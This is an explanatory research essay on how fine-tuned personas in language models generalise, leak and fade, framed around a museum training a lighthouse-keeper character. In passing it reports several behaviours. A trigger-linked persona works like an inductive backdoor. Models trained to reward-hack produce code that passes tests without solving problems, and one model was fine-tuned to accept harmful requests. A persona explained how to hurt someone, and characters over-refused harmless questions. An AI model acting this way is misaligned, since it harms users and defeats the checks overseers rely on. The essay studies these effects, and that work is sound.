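The model that counted 38 states comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Betley, Cocola and colleagues published in December 2025. In each training example, the user asks for a species of bird and the assistant answers with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The examples contain no dates, opinions or old-fashioned prose. GPT-4.1, an instruct model, nevertheless took on a broad 19th-century persona. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

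Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, repeated the training on Qwen3-8B and the instruct model Gemma-3-4b-it. They began every request for an archaic name with "Michael:" and then asked ten general questions, such as how many states the US has and how men and women should divide labour. Trained on 600 archaic examples alone, the models showed a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. The rate rose above 70% in both models when the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users with current bird names as answers.

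Those current names also came from Audubon's book, but training on them alone produced the persona in at most 4.9% of answers. The obsolete names must therefore matter, because the subject of birds and the choice of book can't explain the effect.

The judge in these experiments was lenient. Clarke and colleagues reread 220 answers from Gemma that the judge had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. A stricter reader accepted even fewer. Many of the others contained archaic fragments without a consistent character. At the 55.5% share, a measured rate of 70% would mean a coherent persona in about 39% of answers.

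### Does the model infer an author?

The persona selection model would explain the bird result as a change in which character is speaking. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar *inference account* of models that become broadly malicious after narrow training on bad answers. On this account, training changes the model's representation of whoever wrote those answers. The model uses that representation in every subject, so its behaviour changes in all of them. Similarly, a person who calls a seabird an "Arctic Yager" probably also holds 19th-century views on medicine.

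If that is right, the inference is crude. The researchers' lists from Audubon's book contain 208 obsolete names and 171 that people still use. A naturalist in 1838 who picked names at random from these lists would choose an obsolete one about 55% of the time, and the probability of doing so 208 times in a row is about 10⁻⁵⁴. A modern person who gives obsolete names on purpose fits the dataset far better. But each step of gradient descent uses only a few examples, and each archaic name on its own does point to the 19th century.

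The bird names are also odd training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count six datasets of this general kind in Betley and colleagues' paper, including one of city names. The side effects range from personas from past eras to a pro-Israel slant, and one persona needed only 90 training examples.

Graham and colleagues looked for such effects in data that a business might use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers with a free-market slant, written in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. The model's answers moved to the right on most other subjects they tested, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift on subjects absent from training was 0.19. Left-leaning answers to the same questions shifted the model left by 0.17, and 50 answers in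 the style of a human-resources consultant shifted it left by 0.15.

The direction of this effect is well supported, because it also appeared when the models chose between two fixed options with no judge. Its size is less certain. In Gemma 3 12B, the two economics datasets produced shifts of only 0.04 and 0.09. On OpinionsQA, an outside test of political opinions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

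The tone of the data also mattered. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the usual voice of a chat assistant but kept their content, the shift shrank, possibly because the assistant could easily have written such answers, which makes them weaker evidence for a different speaker. The museum's 1890s lighthouse keeper sounds nothing like the assistant. If the same explanation applies to him, the museum should expect the model to fill in more traits than it would for a company that only wants its assistant to know about tax.

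The models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose right over left, clockwise over anticlockwise and starboard over port. Across questions about physical directions, they chose the "right-coded" option 54% of the time, compared with 47% before training and 42% after left-leaning training. This shift probably comes from an association between words rather than inference about an author, since free-market economists aren't known to prefer those directions.

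Ye and colleagues found an even stranger case with an automated search for datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that bring out a chosen behaviour. One dataset opens with advice on a yellowing monstera, a stripped screw and an emergency fund, for which it recommends a high-yield savings account. After training on it, Qwen3-1.7B gave the year as "around 1892", although nobody from 1892 could have written that advice. The effect was slight. Only six of 81 test answers showed any sign of a past era, and the clearest were all wrong guesses at the year. Perhaps the training made a very small model more willing to guess, and its guesses were inaccurate.

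Such effects can carry over to other models. Of the datasets that the search found for this behaviour, 85% also affected all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried. But retraining doesn't always reproduce the effects. Across 540 datasets for 18 behaviours, only 66% passed the same test when the researchers retrained Qwen3-1.7B, and nearly all of those also produced at least one other behaviour.

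### What the lighthouse keeper's examples leave open

The museum can fill some of these gaps by writing the missing traits into its examples. If no prompt asks about the vote, the training loss doesn't depend on the keeper's opinion of it. One exchange about the vote makes the loss depend on his answer, and several with different wording should lead the model to express the same opinion when it gets questions that aren't in the examples.

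| Left open by the 500 exchanges | What the model might fill in | An exchange that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Any year that had oil lamps | A visitor asks the date, and he says it is March 1894 |
| His views on women and empire | Opinions common in 1890s print | A visitor asks about votes for women, and he says his sister has persuaded him |
| Later inventions | Fluent advice about satellite navigation | A visitor mentions satellites, and he asks what they are |
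| Whether he is a real person | A sincere claim to a human life | A visitor asks in earnest, and he explains that he is an AI playing a part |

None of these experiments tested this remedy, and it has limits. Nobody can list every trait of a character, and an exchange that looks neutral to its writer may not be neutral for the model. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers they had deliberately balanced, the model still ended up to the right of where it started.

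They also describe a quick way to look for gaps before training. They put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and asked it about unrelated subjects. Its answers usually showed the direction in which fine-tuning would later push the model, but not how far. Fine-tuning also sometimes changed the model's answers on subjects where prompting had no effect. The museum could therefore use this method to find traits worth writing down, but not to confirm that it had found them all.

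If the staff ask another language model to write the exchanges, the keeper may also pick up that model's identity. *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* describes an earlier experiment by Zhong in which models fine-tuned on another model's answers often began to identify as that model. In the post's own experiments, how closely a model copied the writing style didn't predict whether it would claim the identity. So even a keeper whose prose is perfect may name the wrong company when a visitor asks who made him.

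The museum can tell a filled-in trait from reversion by asking the original model the same question under the same prompt. If the keeper's opinion of women voting matches the assistant's usual answer, he has reverted on that subject. If he opposes it but the original model doesn't, and no training exchange mentions it, the fine-tuned model has filled in the trait. The museum can address reversion by adding examples in the contexts where the keeper slips back into the assistant, and a filled-in trait by adding examples that state what he should believe. More exchanges about lamp oil would not correct a filled-in trait and could make it worse, since they would strengthen the character without describing any more of him.

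## Trained characters that fade in new formats and long conversations

The museum needs to know in which contexts its keeper slips back into the assistant before it can add examples for them. Some of the best evidence comes from the 33 fine-tuned models that Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built for *Open Character Training* (2025). They fine-tuned each of three small models separately on 11 personas and published the weights, so other researchers could test the same characters in settings the original paper didn't cover.

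The three starting models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, were all instruct models. Some later accounts call them base models, but only in the loose sense that training started from them. When a trained character fades, the model therefore reverts to the assistant persona.

The personas are also closer to the assistant than a lighthouse keeper is. One is sarcastic, another is poetic, another apologises constantly, and a deliberately misaligned one hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. None of them has an occupation or a historical period, and the sarcastic Llama still jokes about being just a language model. The training therefore had to change the assistant's manner but not its identity, which is probably easier. Maiya and colleagues also trained without a prefix because they wanted each character to appear everywhere. For them any fading is a failure, whereas the museum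 wants its keeper to disappear under other prompts.

### From a list of sentences to a character

The training starts with a *constitution*, a handwritten list of about ten sentences in which the character describes itself. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues revised the wording after seeing how early models behaved.

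The next stage is *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, a larger model (GLM 4.5 Air), gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers questions in character. The student answers the same questions without the constitution, so it responds as the usual assistant. Some of the questions come from LIMA, an existing instruction dataset. Others target particular sentences of the constitution, and with these, training needed far fewer examples.

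Direct preference optimization then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answer *r*⁺ to its own answer *r*⁻. Its loss for one question *q* is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{P_\theta(r^+ \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid q)} - \ln\frac{P_\theta(r^- \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

where *P*_ref is the student before training, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and β, here 0.1, sets how much a given change counts. At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the teacher's answer by 10 nats and lowers that of the assistant's answer by 10. The bracket is then 20, β turns it into 2, and the loss falls to 0.13. In answers of 200 tokens, a change of 10 nats is only 0.05 nats per token.

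The second logarithm in this formula is the part that helps against reversion. The museum's supervised fine-tuning only makes the keeper's words more likely, while this loss also makes the assistant's words less likely, though only for the questions in the dataset, which the student answers in a chat. Maiya and colleagues also add a KL penalty for stability and a small amount of the ordinary supervised loss on the teacher's answers.

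In the last stage, called *introspection*, the distilled model writes its own training data. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing the same character on both sides. The model is then trained on these 12,000 transcripts with one epoch (a single pass through the data) of supervised fine-tuning.

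One biography from the nonchalant Llama expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight guiding principles, which largely restated its constitution. The conversations were much more varied. In one, two sarcastic copies discussed in extreme detail what it is like to watch paint dry. This variety matters because a model trained on its own repetitive text tends to become more repetitive. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations reduced this problem.

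Introspection is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out, and the model invents those details. For a lighthouse keeper, the model would write his life story 1,000 times, filling in his religion and politics, and then be trained on the results. This could entrench unwanted traits, but the museum could read the stories before training and delete any it doesn't want, which is easier than guessing beforehand what the model will invent.

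### What the training changed in chat

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to its behaviour, so Maiya and colleagues measured *revealed preferences* instead. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model answers a real user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which trait it chose. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers calculated a score *R* for each trait with the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings:

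$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A trait that scores 200 points more than another should win about 76% of the time.

Training raised the traits that each constitution describes and lowered their opposites, even though the constitutions mostly describe what the character should do. The scores also spread out, so the models had stronger preferences than before. Before training, the three models had different characters. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

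Some of that agreement probably comes from the shared teacher, since all three students learned to imitate GLM 4.5 Air playing a loving character. The same model then judged which traits they showed. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using language models as judges may introduce circularity, and suggest human raters and other judges as a remedy.

The researchers tested whether a character was more than a role by telling the model to drop it. They added one of eight instructions to 500 new questions, such as to "respond in a natural, genuine way that feels true to your real identity". They then trained a small model called ModernBERT as a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had produced an answer. If an instruction makes the model return to the assistant's voice, the classifier can't identify the persona and its score drops.

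The score is F1, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of the answers labelled poetic that really came from the poetic model, and *recall* is the share of the poetic model's answers that the classifier labels poetic:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the poetic model gives 300 answers, and the classifier labels 90 of them poetic but also gives that label to 60 answers from other models. Precision is 90/150 = 0.6, recall is 90/300 = 0.3, and F1 is 0.4. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of F1 across personas. A classifier that picked one of its 11 labels at random would score about 0.09.

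Characters set by a system prompt broke easily and often turned into the generic assistant. Steering held up much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but it did poorly in Qwen. The fine-tuned characters had the highest average scores, and the full training did better than distillation alone.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting. A model made sarcastic by a system prompt is right to stop when asked to stop role-playing. The trained model has no instruction to set aside, and if sarcasm is now its default, a sarcastic answer may be the natural one. The test shows that training changed the default persona, as Maiya and colleagues intended, but it doesn't measure how well each method maintains a character when nobody objects to it.

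Another of their tests is closer to ordinary use. The *original* model answers a question in its assistant voice, the user writes "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model gives the next answer. The classifier's F1 on this second answer was as follows:

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

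When the model had only been trained with distillation, a single earlier reply in the assistant's voice was therefore enough to bring the assistant back in a fair number of cases. Introspection removed most of this effect, but it also added more training. There was no comparison with an equal amount of ordinary chat in character, so it isn't yet clear how much of the gain comes from the introspection itself. Maiya and colleagues say further work should vary the amount and source of the introspective data.

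Qwen has the lowest scores in both rows. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert, who co-wrote the paper, attributes this kind of difference to the original models, because Qwen's built-in personality is more rigid and harder for character training to remove. The scores are consistent with Qwen's role prior favouring the assistant more strongly, but three models are too few to establish this.

Training also produced more coherent answers than steering or prompting. When steered towards sarcasm, Llama answered a question about vaccines with long hyphenated strings in capital letters. The judge preferred the fully trained models to the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. It also preferred the trained Llama and Qwen to their prompted versions in about 90% of comparisons. It preferred the trained Gemma in only 56.5%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so training and prompting could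 easily be tied for that model.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on general ability, except in the misaligned persona, whose constitution includes instructions to give misleading answers. They tested three personas on five standard benchmarks, and the results mostly support this. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the loving Llama scored 65.3%, down from 67.4% before training, while the misaligned one scored 53.9%. However, the loving and flourishing versions of Qwen both lost about seven points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and gained more than ten on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. These changes far exceed the standard errors, so the training altered something in Qwen even though its average score barely moved.

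### The same characters writing emails

In 2026, other researchers tested the published models outside chat. They used 10 of the 11 personas because they couldn't get the weights of the misaligned one.

Their test ran each model as an *agent*, a model that carries out a task by calling software tools. The model received a long system prompt describing the tools and the circumstances, followed by a user's task. It then issued commands in a structured data format, and the researchers simulated the results, until the model sent an email. They gave the body of the email to Maiya and colleagues' classifier. They chose emails because a character should have room to show in free prose, even when the model is working on a task.

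In chat, the classifier recognised the fully trained characters with a macro-F1 of 0.94 in Llama, 0.91 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen. In emails, the scores fell by at least 30 points in every model, to between 0.29 and 0.55.

The original scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.86 came from the "Tell me more" test, while the new chat scores came from plain questions with no earlier reply. The new scores are therefore not a direct reproduction, although the researchers described them as one. The similar numbers still show that the models and the classifier work in chat, so a fault in the setup is unlikely to explain the drop in emails.

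| Stage of training | Macro-F1 in emails |
|---|---|
| Original instruct model | about chance |
| After distillation | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| After distillation and introspection | 0.29 to 0.55 |

The characters partly carry over to emails, and each stage of training helps. After distillation alone, they show only faintly. The gain from introspection agrees with Anthropic's finding in alignment training that rich descriptions of a character carry over to new situations better than demonstrations alone.

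The classifier has no label for a plain assistant, so it assigns a persona even to emails that show none. Macro-F1 is also an average across personas, so a score of 0.4 might come from a few that persist well and several that disappear, and the researchers did find large differences between personas. For both reasons, a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the character appears in 40% of emails.

### Is the model right to drop its character?

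A commenter on the email test suggested that the model is behaving correctly, keeping its character but leaving it out of emails that go out in the user's name. A sarcastic assistant that writes to the user's landlord in a polite, neutral voice is doing what a competent secretary would do, and it may still be sarcastic when it replies to the user.

The classifier may also explain the apparent fading. It learned to recognise the personas from chat answers, and emails have greetings, sign-offs and a different length. It might therefore miss the persona in a poetic email that a human reader would recognise at once.

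Asking for the same email in ordinary chat would help, because that removes the tools while keeping the email. But the commenter noted a difficulty, which is that the model would usually still be writing on the user's behalf. A full control therefore also needs an email that the assistant sends in its own name, and a message to its own user in the middle of a task. The three explanations predict different results:

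| What the model writes | If tool use weakens the character | If the model is being discreet | If the classifier can't read emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's email, in ordinary chat | Recognised | Missed | Missed |
| An email in its own name, in ordinary chat | Recognised | Recognised | Missed |
| A message to its own user, during tool use | Missed | Recognised | Recognised |

Human readers could check the classifier more directly, or the teacher model could write test emails for it with a constitution in the system prompt. If the classifier failed to recognise the teacher's deliberately sarcastic emails, it would not be useful for classifying other emails.

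Nobody has run this control on the published models, but existing results limit what it could find. The classifier's scores on emails rose from about chance to as high as 0.55 with more training, so it can recognise at least some characters there. The rise is also some evidence against the discreet secretary explanation, because a model that deliberately kept its character out of users' emails should keep doing so after introspection, although a stronger character might also make a model less discreet. Differences between personas could help test this explanation, since a discreet model would leave out sarcasm, which could harm the user, but would have little reason to leave out a loving tone.

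Most likely, the characters do weaken during tool use, but the email scores exaggerate how much. Several features of the setting favour the assistant persona, including the long system prompt, which describes a job, and the bounded task. Bounded tasks also kept Lu and colleagues' untrained models near the assistant persona. The test changed all of these features at once, so even the full control would not show which matters most.

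The museum's remedy depends on why the character fades. If a visitor asks the keeper to draft a note to an aunt, a plain note is correct. If the museum sends visitors a letter signed by the keeper, it should sound like him. If tool use weakens the character, the training data needs examples of him using tools. Chat examples about letters would not be enough.

### Does this happen in larger models?

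The models in the email test have at most eight billion parameters, but larger models with much longer training may also struggle to hold their characters. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

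This is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But it comes from a company that has trained its models' character for years and has good reason to want that training to carry over. Lindsey's team now wants to use models' internal activations to predict the effects of a round of training, partly because Claude has misbehaved in real systems.

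### A hundred rounds with a prompted character

A character might fade as a conversation gets longer, even if the format stays the same. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Personas?* with conversations of more than 100 rounds, each a user's message and the model's reply. They used seven instruct models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. A system prompt assigned the character, and no model had extra training for it.

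There were two kinds of conversation. *Persona-directed* ones were like interviews, with questions about the character's life and tastes. *Goal-oriented* ones used requests that real people had made to language models, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

To see how a conversation affects a model's later behaviour, the researchers cut each one off at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same set of test questions at every cut. A conversation of 102 rounds, for example, would be cut at rounds 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on. Since only the history differs between cuts, any change in the answer to a question must come from the history. This complements Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message mostly determines how close a model is to the assistant, by showing that the earlier conversation still makes a difference when the latest message is fixed.

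The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, on all three of the study's ratings: what the character knows, how it speaks, and whether it avoids remarks such as calling itself a language model. They faded faster when the user asked for help with tasks, even after the researchers controlled for token count. They faded less in larger models, but still significantly in the largest.

Two other measurements show that the models were going back to the assistant and not just getting worse. In personality interviews, the models' answers moved away from the character's known personality as the conversations went on, and towards the answers of the same model with no character assigned. The researchers also searched for groups of words that distinguish a character from the plain model. At the start, Gemini playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, often used "Magnificent", while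 the plain model used phrases such as "As an AI". Over the conversation, the characters' words became rarer and the assistant's more common, and the number of distinguishing patterns fell by 41%.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that as a conversation grows, it dilutes the system prompt until the model falls back on its "strong pretrained priors." But in their experiment the model falls back on the assistant persona, a default that pretraining alone did not produce.

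The return of the assistant had some benefits. Across all the models, the characters became more likely to refuse harmful requests, approaching the plain model's refusal rate. Gemma's Lestat, for example, explained how to hurt someone with pressure points at the start of the conversation but refused after 102 rounds. The characters also became better at following general instructions during the interviews.

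A simple return to the plain model doesn't explain the refusals of harmless questions as well. The characters refused these questions more often than the plain model from the start, so a return to it should have made refusals rarer. Instead, they became more frequent during the interviews. After 102 rounds, Gemma playing the witch Mary Sibley would not explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, although it had readily done so at round 0. A model that keeps a dark character while the assistant comes back may become more likely to treat innocent questions as harmful than either the character or the assistant would be alone.

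### What this implies for trained characters

None of these characters was trained, so we can't use how quickly they faded to predict how quickly the museum's keeper will. The possible causes are still relevant to him, though some apply more than others.

Dilution of the system prompt should hardly affect characters like those of Maiya and colleagues, which have no prompt, but it is a greater risk for the museum's keeper. He should appear only under the museum's opening lines, and the better the training achieves this, the more he depends on the model responding to those lines in round 50 as it did in round 1.

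The model's own earlier replies are another likely cause. Every recipe written in a neutral voice is evidence that the assistant is speaking rather than the character, and in Bigelow and colleagues' additive model, this evidence accumulates. Training doesn't remove this effect. In the "Tell me more" test, one neutral reply noticeably weakened the distilled characters. The fully trained ones mostly withstood it, but nobody tested them against 20 neutral replies in a row. Trained characters have some protection because they write fewer neutral replies to begin with.

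The email results suggest that practical tasks pull trained characters back towards the assistant too.

The obvious experiment is to run the same 100-round conversations on Maiya and colleagues' published models, with the character trained, prompted, or both. Their introspection stage includes ten-turn conversations, so the experiment could show whether trained characters begin to fade soon after that length. If they do, longer training conversations might fix the problem. If they fade at the same rate as prompted characters, storing a character in the weights protects it less than one would hope.

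For most uses, the early rounds matter far more than the hundredth. The conversations in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with language models. A visitor who asks the keeper four questions will never see him fade from length alone, but may well see him fade on the second question if it asks him to book a table.

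## A trait that left its persona: OpenAI's goblins and the experiments that followed

Even if the museum gets its lighthouse keeper to stay in character, his habits may turn up in letters to donors. Something similar happened to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of its models came to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors, which the company traced to training a single optional personality.

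This was reinforcement learning on a production model, not a small fine-tune, but it shares an important feature with the museum's plan. Both use a system prompt and training to create the personality. OpenAI's prompt described the personality, and training rewarded the model for playing it well only when that prompt was present.

### A reward meant for one personality

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics in its answers. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check for those words too. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

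The use of creature words rose more with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that they were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A prompt that asks for playful language might produce some mentions of goblins even without training. To check whether training had increased them, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had tried to reward a style, but its scoring unintentionally favoured creature metaphors.

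More surprisingly, as the words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

When a rare word becomes more common by the same factor in two contexts, training has added about the same amount to its log-odds in both. In an invented example, goblins start out in 0.5% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others, and training makes them 20 times as common in both. The rates rise to 10% and 0.2%, an increase of about 3 nats in log-odds for each. Narrowness, the difference between the two rates, rises from about 0.5 to 9.8 percentage points. This makes the habit look much more confined to Nerdy, although training strengthened it equally in both contexts. For rare traits, it is therefore useful to compare ratios as well as differences.

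The figures from released models are less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

Goblins became about 40 times as common in Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common in the default personality, which is far from the same proportion. The chart compares real conversations with two released models that differ in many ways, while the other comparison follows one model through training, with and without a single prompt. Both support the conclusion that the habit spread beyond Nerdy, but the chart gives reason to doubt that it spread evenly. The increase was largest in the personalities that sound most like Nerdy, which would make sense if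 the trait spread mainly to similar voices. Quirky may also have had its own rewards that favoured creatures.

### The loop through reused answers

Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which it thinks made goblins more common still. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

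This loop can remove whatever confined the trait. Suppose the museum later trains the next version on the model's best answers, including a few donor letters with a stray mention of the fog. Those mentions began as a side effect, but the loss now rewards them directly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. That drop is weak evidence about the model itself, because if one personality produces two-thirds of the goblins, removing it gets rid of about two-thirds of them without changing any weights. GPT-5.5 is better evidence of what the model had learned, because it never had a Nerdy personality and used creature words even more than GPT-5.4.

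To fix the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company used a prompt to suppress the habit in that model. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the published instructions for Codex forbid mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. PC Gamer called this a band-aid, which is fair because the habit is still in the weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the ban for anyone who wants the creatures back.

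The company did not retrain a model without the Nerdy reward, or without the reused answers, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. It also published no experiment on why a habit rewarded under one prompt appears under others.

### One explanation for both leakage and reversion

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied that question in two small instruct models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It proposes that the default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, even when a prompt assigns another character. If the training prefix brings out something close to the default persona, fine-tuning changes this shared part, and the new behaviour spreads. If the prefix brings out a very different character, fine-tuning mostly changes that character, and the behaviour stays with it.

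On this account, reversion and leakage have the same origin. The model goes back to its default persona under any prompt that doesn't call for the trained one, so the trained trait leaks into those prompts if fine-tuning has also changed the default.

A simple test motivated the idea. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt, and then tried the original and fine-tuned models under prompts with opposite instructions:

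| System prompt during the test | Original model accepts | Fine-tuned model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept every request | 76.1% | 100% |

Neither instruction fully overrode the default. The original model still refused about a quarter of the requests when told to accept everything, and the fine-tuned model still accepted about a quarter when told to refuse harmful ones.

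### Narrowness and persona distance

The main experiment trained models in four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about maths problems, praising users for their answers, and writing code that passes the tests in the prompt without solving the problem (a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the task's author didn't intend). For each behaviour, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate LoRA under each of 15 prefixes on each of two models, for a total of 120 fine-tunes.

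The prefixes included "You are a helpful assistant", the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, personas such as a merchant, an angel and an alchemist's homunculus, and a string of gibberish. All 15 fine-tunes for a given behaviour and model used the same training examples, so any difference between them must come from the prefix or from chance.

Each fine-tuned model then faced new questions under its own prefix and under the others. If *B*(*s*; *s*_tr) is the rate of the behaviour under prefix *s* in a model trained under *s*_tr, narrowness is

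$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{off}}} B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$$

Here *S*_off is the set of other prefixes, except those that explicitly ask for the behaviour. Brief reasoning has no rate, so the researchers calculated the percentage by which answers were shorter under the training prefix than under the others.

*Persona distance* measures how differently a prefix makes the model process the same text. It needs only the original model, before any fine-tuning. The researchers put each prefix in front of 10,000 passages from the web, recorded the activations at the last input token, and averaged them to get a vector μ for each layer ℓ. They then compared this vector with the one for the default prefix *s*₀, which has no added system prompt:

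$$d(s, s_0) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s),\ \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\right]$$

The set 𝓛 contains nine middle layers. The distances are small. Before training, the Nerdy sentence was 0.0221 from the default, an angle of about 12 degrees.

Fine-tunes under more distant prefixes stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Distance is useful for choosing between prefixes, but even a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variance in narrowness. (The paper's abstract says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default persona, but the results show the opposite.)

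Whether this distance measures a *persona* is also debatable. Gibberish has no personality, and a prefix can change a model's activations for reasons unrelated to character. Perhaps an unusual prefix is easier for the model to recognise, and so easier to tie a behaviour to.

Another experiment in the paper makes that explanation less likely. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each time under one of four unusual system prompts. They then measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions:

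| Training prefix | Rate under that prefix | Rate under other prefixes | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.2 |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
| A homunculus | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |

The session number identifies the training context as precisely as the homunculus does, yet it barely confined the behaviour. A distinctive prefix apparently isn't enough, and one that changes who is speaking works better. The comparison covers only one persona and three strings, so the evidence is only suggestive.

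The museum can use this when it writes its opening lines. "You are a helpful guide at a maritime museum" is probably close to the default persona, so training under it would risk putting mentions of fog into the donor letters. A few sentences describing an 1890s lighthouse keeper, his duties and his way of speaking are probably much further from the default. The museum could measure how far several drafts are from the default persona before training on any of them.

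### Where the trained behaviour sits

Zhao and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out which parts of the input the learned behaviour depends on. They ran a fine-tuned model on a question but, at one layer, replaced its activations at certain tokens with those of the original model. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the replaced activations were contributing to it.

In models whose behaviour stayed narrow, replacing the activations at the prefix had more effect than replacing those at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. The reverse was true in models whose behaviour spread. Most of the effect came from the middle layers. For instance, in the Qwen model that learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", replacing the layer 16 activations at the opening of the assistant's turn cut the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

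Part of this result is expected, since a behaviour that appears only under one prefix must depend on that prefix somehow. The result for broad behaviours is more informative because it suggests that the model stores the shared change at a place in the conversation that no system prompt can remove. But patching that place removed only about a third of the reward hacking in the example, so the default persona can't be stored there alone.

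### Moving a prefix closer to the default

A correlation leaves open whether distance causes narrowness, so the researchers changed the distance and watched what happened. In one set of experiments, they trained a model twice, first with no system prompt and then under a persona prefix. The results for goblins, averaged over three such prefixes, were as follows:

| Training | Goblins under the persona prefix | Goblins under other prefixes |
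|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prefix only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prefix | 72.8% | 68.0% |

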